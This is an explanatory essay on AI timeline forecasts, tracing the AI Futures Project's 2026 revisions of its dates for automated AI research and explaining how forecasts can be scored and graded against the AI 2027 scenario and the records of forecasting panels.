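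In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters had moved their predicted dates later. The Guardian said in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The dates had moved later, but according to AI Futures Project, the articles made three mistakes about how far they had moved and whose dates they were.

When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten gave medians later than 2027, but the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident of a 2027 arrival. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's output at median parameters, and the Post also compared that mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The default forecast on the model's website used Lifland's parameters, as stated there, but the same four papers treated it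 as Kokotajlo's.

These choices change the size of the delay a lot. If we treat a forecast that gives only a year as meaning the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's old mode of 2027 is about three and a half years before his new TED-AI median of December 2030. His old and new medians are two and a half years apart. Comparing modes gives a delay of only about a year, because the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes has a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030. Comparing the old mode with the new model's SC date under Lifland's parameters gives four and a half years, but this mixes two people's views as well as two statistics.

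The group accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison "tricky" because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. A reader of the AI Futures Project's own blog had trouble too, describing the change as a move from 2027 to 2031. A reply there, apparently from Kokotajlo, said that for him it was more like 2027 to 2029.

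### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

Events accounted for much more of the April 2026 revision. AI Futures Project switched to the newer version of METR's tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland then both shortened their doubling-time estimates, and Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought AC required. His median date for AC came forward by about a year and a half, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

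The group also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The group gave a little weight to repeated statements by researchers at AI companies that automated research was close. It argued that if nobody at those companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some of them expecting it must count slightly in favour.

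In August the group described its timelines as slightly shorter. Lifland and colleagues put more emphasis on the new uplift and revenue methods, which had made them somewhat more confident. But even a small change in the forecast date can greatly change the time left. Kokotajlo's median forecast put AC nearly four years away at the end of December 2025, a little over two years away in April, and 15 months away in August. The passage of time without AC would normally have moved the median date later.

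Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast in August, noticed evidence that the group wasn't yet using to forecast when AC would arrive. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. By November, research taste was central to the group's forecast.

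### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. By their estimate, the AI 2027 scenario reaches that speed-up five months later.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, with Kokotajlo's parameters, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. In response, the group kept only the simulation runs in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. The median arrival date for SAR in those runs was February 2027.

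The date is so early because, in a typical surviving run, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then speeds up progress. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR arrived later because the speed-up had grown more slowly in those runs.

The group compared this result with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
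|---|---|
| Model filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

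Only one of the two dates for research taste allows for uncertainty in the parameters. For uplift per ECI point, the later date assumes that staff reports are accurate. The earlier one assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, which makes the recent rise steeper. Most of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so they tend to give dates that are too late. When staff overestimate their own uplift, the last method gives earlier dates.

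Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence. The filtered model assumes that METR's estimate is right, and nearly all the data come from one company. The two methods that depend least on METR's estimate extrapolate Anthropic's automation figures and staff reports, and they give late 2027 and mid-2028 respectively. Based on those two alone, SAR in 2027 would be about as likely as not, so calling it "likely" would be hard to justify.

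### How far one report should move a forecast

The case for a large revision is that someone who gave an outcome a 4% chance and then sees it happen should change their mind a lot. Davidson gave two reasons to expect automation sooner if METR is right: AI is already closer to automating research than he had thought, and it is getting closer at a faster rate. Cotra had similarly written, four days before the group published, that a naive reading implied much shorter timelines than the AI 2027 team had projected. Her view isn't fully independent, since she thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for their help with the post.

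There was also evidence beyond METR's report. Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before the report had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. A single company produced all of this, but that matters less for SAR than for many other forecasts, because only one company has to build it.

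However, the speed-up of 1.7 was inferred, not directly observed. It combines an estimate that has a wide range with a guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence. Filtering the model as though the number were exact ignores this uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress this much, and thinks METR is four times as likely to report such a speedup if it has happened as if it hasn't. METR's report should then raise her probability to only 14%. To reach 50%, she would have to think METR 24 times as likely to report the speedup if it has happened. If she had started at 15% because she didn't fully trust her model, the fourfold ratio would raise her probability to 41%. So the group must either have trusted its August model much less than the 4% suggests or have considered METR's report extremely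 reliable. Both are reasonable, but the filtered model doesn't show how much of the revision depends on each.

The lower estimates would also have been much less surprising. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate for all developers as 1.4, which would put AI's contribution at only about 1.3.

Filtering also assumes that the correct explanation is somewhere among the simulations, but a result this unlikely is evidence that the model has the wrong structure. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model was wrong, and a 20% chance of such a large speed-up if it was, then seeing the speed-up raises the chance that the model is wrong to 36%. The few runs that survive the filter may have reached 1.7 for reasons that don't apply to Anthropic, in which case they are little help in predicting what happens next. The post reports a search for the reason the model failed, which reached no strong conclusions.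 It also warns that it was written quickly and might contain modelling errors, though it considers them very unlikely to change the main result.

In August, the group judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of AI 2027, with AI's effect on research well behind most of the group's other measures. Three months later, that effect appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing probably means that the August estimate was too low, METR's is too high, or both.

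Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. This criticism is fair, since the group's model still gave the speed-up a less than 4% chance in August. Part of the jump in the forecasts was therefore catching up, and METR's report contained less new information than the jump suggests.

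The evidence justified moving the forecast date for SAR much earlier, and publishing within five days was better than waiting for the next quarterly update. The evidence doesn't clearly justify every author calling 2027 likely, because that requires taking METR's central estimate almost at face value. A forecaster who gave more weight to the lower estimates could reasonably keep the probability for 2027 below 50%.

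### Were these good revisions?

One revision broke the rule that forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. When Kokotajlo mentioned his private information in December 2025, he said he would revisit his forecast within a few months and added, "I currently expect this update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines". He should have shortened his timelines then, because his published median was later than his own evidence supported. In April 2026 he moved the median about 18 months earlier, and he may have already expected part of that change in December.

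He handled other evidence better by saying beforehand how he would react to it, which makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence later. He said his timelines would shorten if time horizons kept growing fast or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen if revenue grew twofold or less. By April, time horizons had kept growing fast and Anthropic's revenue was still on its tenfold trend, and he shortened his timelines as he had said he would.

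We can learn almost nothing about this series by comparing movement with uncertainty. From April 2025 to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to about mid-2029. The squared changes, including the smaller steps along the way, add up to about 5 square years. His forecast had an 80% interval at least 23 years wide, and even a bell curve of that width has a variance of about 80 square years. Lifland's squared changes add up to about 10 square years, and his forecast was even wider. Medians are only a rough substitute for means, but with distributions this broad, both men could have reversed course many more times without breaking the rule.

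Lifland's earlier record is more suspicious. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his median earlier five times in a row, although the passage of time alone tends to push a median later. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would be 1 in 16. AI progress may have surprised him each time. But he had started by deliberately correcting for other people's bias towards short timelines, and he may have been slow to give up that correction.

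Critics have also accused the group of moving the goalposts. One commenter comparing AI 2027 with events complained that the scenario was annoying to grade because the group kept saying it was faster than they had really expected. A member of the group answered that it was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. This matches what the group said at publication. Still, readers may take the year in the title as the forecast, and anyone who wanted the medians had to look for them.

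The headline milestone also changed, from SC in April 2025 to AC in December 2025 and SAR in November 2026. This could hide a missed forecast if each new milestone were easier than the last. AC is easier than SC, and with Lifland's parameters the December model reached AC about a year before SC. The headline date still became later in December, so the change to AC made the delay look smaller but didn't hide it. In November 2026 the group changed to SAR, which is harder than AC, and still gave an earlier date, so the change of milestone can't explain why the date became earlier.

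The group also answers that it had always promised to revise in both directions, and it has done so. The November post's title says that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", which obscures how much the claim has changed. In 2025 the year was only a mode, the single most likely year, whereas all of the authors now consider SAR in 2027 more likely than not. This is close to what Kokotajlo believed from late 2022 to January 2025, but Lifland had never published so early a date before.

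### Two forecasters outside the group

Ryan Greenblatt, whose views had influenced Kokotajlo's, also changed direction. In early 2025 he saw reasonably compelling arguments for progress fast enough that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. In a later post for Redwood Research, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because he had seen how much AI agents could do on software tasks that are easy to check.

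Greenblatt still didn't expect what METR reported. He had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That forecast was consistent with how much Greenblatt thought AI was helping researchers. In a private estimate that the AI Futures Project used in August, he put labour uplift at 1.7. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that uplift makes software progress about 1.3 times as fast, and if software supplies half of all progress, the overall speed-up is 1.15. If METR is right, his estimate of labour uplift was far too low for Anthropic by the autumn.

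Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a 13 November essay about AI's rapid progress in mathematics, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That progress was a major reason for his revision, and anyone can check the mathematical results. His revision therefore depends less on Anthropic's confidential data than the AI Futures Project's does, but it also assumes that progress in solving mathematical problems carries over to AI research.

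## How to score a forecast before its date arrives

In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed by more than two years about when AC would arrive, and it may be years before anyone knows who was closer. But both also gave probabilities for earlier dates, so readers can start scoring their forecasts as those dates pass.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In the versions below, a lower number is better. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Countdown Regression*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they state what they really believe. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest proper rule is the Brier score:

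Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes the event has a 30% chance and states p expects a score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest when p is 0.3. Without the square, the rule would be improper, because the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4p and the same person would do best by stating 0%.

The logarithmic score is −ln(probability given to what happened). It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does, and it is infinite if that probability was 0%. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied in November. If METR is right, that is a logarithmic score of at least 3.2. A forecast of 0.4% would have scored 5.5, but the Brier scores for 4% and 0.4% are almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.99. The logarithmic score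 is therefore better for judging forecasts of unlikely events.

For a whole distribution of dates, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

F(s) is the forecast chance that the milestone arrives by time s, and t is when it arrived. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, which gives a result in years. A forecaster who named a single date and was two years out scores 2. If a forecaster gave any probability to "never", the second integral is infinite, so the scorer has to choose a final date at which to stop.

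### When the milestone hasn't arrived

Statisticians have the same problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. They call such data right-censored, meaning we know only that the event had not happened by a certain time (*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, 2023).

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) solves this by limiting the forecast in the same way as the data. It puts all the probability after the check date c into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary scoring rule. The table uses this method to score two invented forecasts from April 2025 as of November 2026, when the milestone has not arrived. Both forecasts are lognormal with a sigma of 0.8.

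| Rule | Score for "not yet" | Forecast with a median of October 2028 | Forecast with a median of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | F(c)² | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | −ln(1 − F(c)) | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| CRPS | ∫₀ᶜ F(s)² ds | 3 days | 32 days |

If the milestone arrives before the check date, the CRPS must still stop at that date. Avati and colleagues proposed a version that ran on to infinity in this case, which they believed was proper, but Jonkers and colleagues report that later work showed it need not be. That version doesn't penalize probability placed after the check date if the milestone arrives after it, but heavily penalizes probability placed in the distant future if the milestone arrives before it. Forecasters therefore do best by claiming that if the milestone hasn't arrived by the check date, it will arrive the next day.

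Until the milestone arrives, all three rules give a perfect score of zero to someone who said it never would. Before then, the scores can penalise only forecasts of early arrival. A sceptic's good score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of skill.

### Why a single miss is weak evidence

Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, another gave it 40%, and it didn't arrive. The first gave 90% to what happened and the second gave 60%, a ratio of 1.5. An observer who had trusted them equally should now think it 60% likely that the first has the better view. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16, and that sixteenfold ratio overstates how strongly the result favors the first forecaster. Their logarithmic scores, 0.11 and 0.51, show the strength of the evidence more directly, because they differ by the logarithm of 1.5.

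If the milestone had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the second forecaster by 4 to 1. A miss is weaker evidence because both forecasters expected one.

The same calculation works for the real disagreement about AC. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and Lifland's published percentiles imply roughly a 20% chance that AC arrives by then. If AC hasn't arrived by that date, and nobody has slowed development, the evidence will favour Lifland by about 1.6 to 1. If it still hasn't arrived by April 2030, the ratio will be nearly 5 to 1.

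If one forecaster gave each of eight independent events a 10% chance, another gave each 40%, and none happened, the results would favour the first forecaster by 26 to 1. But AI questions about the same year are far from independent. One survey for 2025 asked five questions about benchmarks, four about risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, one about revenue and one about public attention. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that about half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. One good new training method could raise all of those benchmark scores at once.

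A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With 11 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is 1.8. Nobody knows the true correlation, but even at 0.2 the effective number would be only 3.7. A forecaster who does well on all 11 may simply have guessed correctly that 2025 would be a fast year.

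### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

Because the main milestones provide so little evidence for so long, the AI Futures Project also grades AI 2027 on what the scenario said would happen along the way. For each indicator, the group estimates a pace of progress, which is roughly

pace = time the scenario took to reach today's real level ÷ time that has really passed

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 to $500 billion in October, six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two to three months. The group graded this at 44%.

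The table shows some of the results that AI Futures Project published in February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025.

| Indicator | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
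| Largest training run | grows substantially | probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| AI's uplift to software research | rises from its level in early 2025 | ends the year near where the scenario began |

The group averaged the results within each category, then combined the categories in several ways. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which it summarised as about 65%. In July it added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. In August, AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it included and how it averaged them.

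The averaging method determines how much weight the predictions about computing power get, and progress there was mostly on schedule. Suppose the seven compute predictions had an average pace of 0.95 and the other eight, in four categories of two, had an average of 0.57. The mean of all 15 predictions would be 0.75, but the mean of the five category averages would be 0.65. These numbers are invented, but the group's real results under the two methods differed by the same amount.

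The score also depends on which predictions the group grades. In August it dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly wrong one for SWE-bench, and its late-2025 compute predictions. It also stopped grading a prediction about Chinese computing power because it lacked data. Dropping old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to find out how fast AI is moving now. But part of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may come from the change in method, so the rise doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

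Counting successes leaves as much room for choice as measuring pace. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent project, followed 53 predictions and rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Nine others were not yet testable, and 13 were only "emerging". Leaving out the untestable predictions raises the success rate to 61%, and leaving out both groups raises it to 87%. These rates can't be compared with a pace of 65%, because a prediction can be right about what happens without showing how fast events are moving.

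### The 17% objection

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important result. The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the group's grade for that indicator was only 17%. It argued that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average without showing much about how useful AI is in the real world.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that 17% was a pace and not a level. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI was slowing developers down. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for April. Kokotajlo said the line had about the slope they expected but started lower. He also pointed out that AI companies' revenue, which is closely tied to real-world usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. (Lifland's reply described the pace as "17%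 slower" than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%, so it is easy to see why readers were confused.)

The same data can give a forecast very different grades, depending on what is measured. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 10% faster in April 2025 and expects this to reach 50% after nine months, but the true figures are 2.6% and 13%. She was exactly right about the growth rate, because the gain grew fivefold in both cases. The actual gain was 26% of what she predicted at each date. Progress ran at only 16% of her predicted pace, because it took nine months to reach 13% and she had expected that after about six weeks.

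The reply is therefore correct about what the number means, but the lower starting point still matters. In this example it puts reality seven and a half months behind the forecast, and the AI Futures Project accepts that its own revision reflects a real delay. The data are also poor, so a grade based on them can't support much confidence either way. The AI Futures Project wrote that it wished it had better estimates of uplift, and one reader noted that staff estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

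### Why a constant pace misleads

The simplest way to use a measured pace is to stretch the rest of the scenario. In August the group calculated the date for AC as

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75

which is mid-2027. The table repeats this for other paces, and for ASI, which the scenario's "race" ending reaches in December 2027.

| Pace | AC | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | early 2028 | autumn 2029 |
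| 65% | end of 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| 90% | early 2027 | spring 2028 |

This assumes that the pace will stay the same, but it can change even if the growth rate doesn't. In the example of the 17% objection, both curves grow at the same rate, so reality stays seven and a half months behind the forecast. The measured pace still rises from 16% after nine months to 58% after 18 months and 79% after three years. A forecaster who projected the first figure forward would have predicted a much longer delay.

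The pace of progress can also change because its causes change. The scenario's early predictions mostly extended existing trends, while the later ones depend on AI speeding up AI research. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged in October 2025 that accurate early predictions aren't necessarily strong evidence that the later ones will be accurate. If AI helps research less than predicted, progress will fall further behind the scenario over time.

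A low early score can also be a poor guide to later progress. In February 2026, uplift received the worst grade for capabilities. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that a closely related indicator, AI's effect on the speed of progress, had taken 19 months to reach a level that the scenario reached after 24, which is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

Progress that matches a scenario is also weak evidence for it if people who reject the scenario expected the same progress. A sceptic commenting on an early check of AI 2027 wrote that their technical expectations only started to differ much from the scenario's at the start of 2027, so even a perfect grade for 2025 would have given them little reason to change their mind. They doubted the later step in which AI research no longer needs people. Second Thoughts also argued that explosive and slower views of AI make much the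 same predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland expected useful evidence earlier, but worried that people would fail to update on it because it wouldn't be obvious. It is therefore best to grade indicators on which rival forecasts already differ, such as research uplift, even though they are harder to measure than benchmark scores.

### Unclear questions

Many disputes about whether a forecast came true are about what the forecaster predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, so they were late "by weeks, not months". Commenters disagreed about almost every part of this conclusion.

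One problem was that "August" could mean the beginning or the end of the month. The scenario came out on 3 April, and the results in question came six months later, at the end of September. The pace is therefore 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, if August means the beginning of the month, and 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, if it means the end.

Another difficulty was that the test had changed. The scenario predicted 65% on OSWorld, a set of basic computer tasks, but a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, had since replaced it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on the new version. There was no simple way to convert scores between the versions, because one older model had scored higher on the new one than on the old one, while another had scored lower. A commenter estimated that the best score on the original test was about 56% and that progress was 46% slower than predicted.

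People also disagreed about SWE-bench Verified scores. The check used 80% for Claude Opus 4.1, while the AI Futures Project later used 74.5%. A commenter objected to counting scores from runs in which a model makes many attempts in parallel and submits the best.

Broader milestones are harder to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer what Anthropic meant by "powerful AI" before assessing the forecast. It settled on abilities such as automating AI research almost completely, but Anthropic could reasonably say it had meant something else. A forecaster can also give two predictions for the same date. For the end of 2026, the AI Futures Project gave an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks based on its old model and about a year based on a path fitted to its new one. A three-month horizon would be well above the first prediction and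 well below the second.

### Grading the wrong forecast

AI 2027 follows its authors' most likely year, not their medians, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they were too optimistic overall. Lifland's median for SC was 2030, and the scenario would reach SC in mid-2030 at a pace of only about 37%. Even the February result of 65% was well above that, so on a simple projection AI was behind the scenario but ahead of Lifland's own forecast.

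A conditional forecast can be scored only while its condition holds. Suppose a forecaster gives dates for SAR that assume no deliberate slowdown, and governments halt AI development in 2028. Readers can score the forecast against SAR's absence up to the halt, but they can't count the years after it as misses. Jonkers and colleagues' method handles this if the date of the halt is unrelated to when SAR would have arrived. But governments are more likely to intervene when SAR looks close. Halts would then mainly remove cases in which SAR was about to arrive, which would make forecasters who expected slow progress look more accurate than they were.

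### Who grades, and against what

Forecasters who grade themselves can choose metrics and interpretations after they know the results, and they are less likely to look for a better metric when the original one makes their forecast look good. In August the AI Futures Project's biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, which it had tied to a particular survey. The survey showed no progress, but the group thought AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. It may be right, and public attention is weak evidence about capabilities anyway.

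Self-grading isn't always lenient. The outside check in October 2025 was more generous to AI 2027 than the group's own grading four months later. The best protection against lenient grading is to let someone else write the questions and decide the answers. A writer at Planned Obsolescence did this for 2025 by entering predictions in a survey run by the forecasting organisation Sage. The writer felt they had been too cautious about benchmarks in earlier years, but had no clear predictions to check. Graders can also state in advance what would change their grades, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* does in its assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

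A score also needs a comparison. Whether an average Brier score of 0.16 is good depends on how hard the questions were. A common measure is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

If extending the trend would have scored 0.20, the forecaster has a skill of 20%. If it would have scored 0.12, the forecaster did worse than the trend. *Checking in on AI-2027* says its author knew of no other predictions from the same period for the benchmarks in question and wished someone had written an equally detailed scenario with slower progress.

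Someone has to choose the baseline when the forecast is made, because there is usually more than one trend to extend. Over 19 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 6.6-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 27-fold. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that even the "continuation of trend" figures he published in March 2025 were too low. A forecaster who beat that baseline might have understood something Todd missed, or might just have been more optimistic in a period of fast progress.

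### A checklist for published timelines

- **Milestone:** Could two people who disagree about AI agree on whether it had arrived?
- **Statistic:** Is the date a mode, a median or the output of a model before any adjustment?
- **Conditions:** What does the forecast assume, and how will anyone score it if the assumption fails?
- **Deadlines:** Does the forecaster give probabilities for several fixed dates, including some within the next year?
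- **Indicators:** What should already have happened if the forecast is right, and would a slower forecast have predicted the same?
- **Grading:** Who chose the metrics and the averaging method, and did they choose before seeing the results?
- **Baseline:** How does the forecast compare with a trend that someone extended on the same day?
- **Track record:** How many of the forecaster's successes had separate causes?

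## What the record of AI forecasts shows

AC and SAR haven't arrived, so forecasts of AI research automation can be judged only by the record on related questions about benchmark scores, revenue and discoveries. On those questions, most groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The size of their errors depended heavily on the group and the topic.

### Forecasting panels

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, answering questions about threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 of 172 questions that resolved first. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

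| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by 65 to 1. But better language models produced all four. If the forecast errors on the four questions have a correlation of 0.5, the questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1.

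The experts may have done better because they were more optimistic, not because they knew more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse there. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

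Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the median didn't clearly beat the algorithm. The institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm.

Nobody can score the tournament's long-range forecasts yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median date for "advanced AI" of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The AI experts gave 9%, but only five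 of them answered.

Some of these answers contradict each other. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100.

The institute's later panel, LEAP, began in mid-2025 and surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts and reports a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The panel answered in August and September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). A year later, AI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the yearly chance is constant,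 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year, so the panel thought such an early success possible but unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. One reader thought this exaggerated the progress because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three in total, though none had solved more than one.

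In April and May 2026, the panel forecast time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

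The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. The two medians imply a doubling time of about seven months until the end of 2026, then around three years for the next doubling. METR has never measured a doubling time close to three years. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, which also implies a sharp slowdown. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps few individuals held both views, but the panel's forecast is hard to defend without a specific reason for progress to stall.

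Some LEAP results are also easy to misread. The institute asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

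Prediction platforms have had more trouble with AI than with other subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by an average of 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 on the AI ones. In early 2026, the 24 traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the betting site Manifold, gave a 4% chance that the best score on the hardest part of this mathematics benchmark would reach 90% by the end of the year. AI had saturated the benchmark by September.

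AI systems now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system that breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. Matching superforecasters is impressive in general, but it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress, which superforecasters have underestimated more than experts have.

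### Forecasts for 2025

In *Language models surprised us* (August 2023), Ajeya Cotra wrote that recent progress had surprised most experts, and urged them to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, later ran a survey of forecasts for 2025, in which Cotra came third out of 421 participants.

Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group expected unusually fast progress. The table gives the benchmark scores around the start of 2025, when people answered, and at the end of that year.

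| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The largest error was 20 points, on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores there, since these would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. The first column makes some forecasts look bolder than they were, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to about 72% and 24%, and the organisers updated the figures only after some people had answered.

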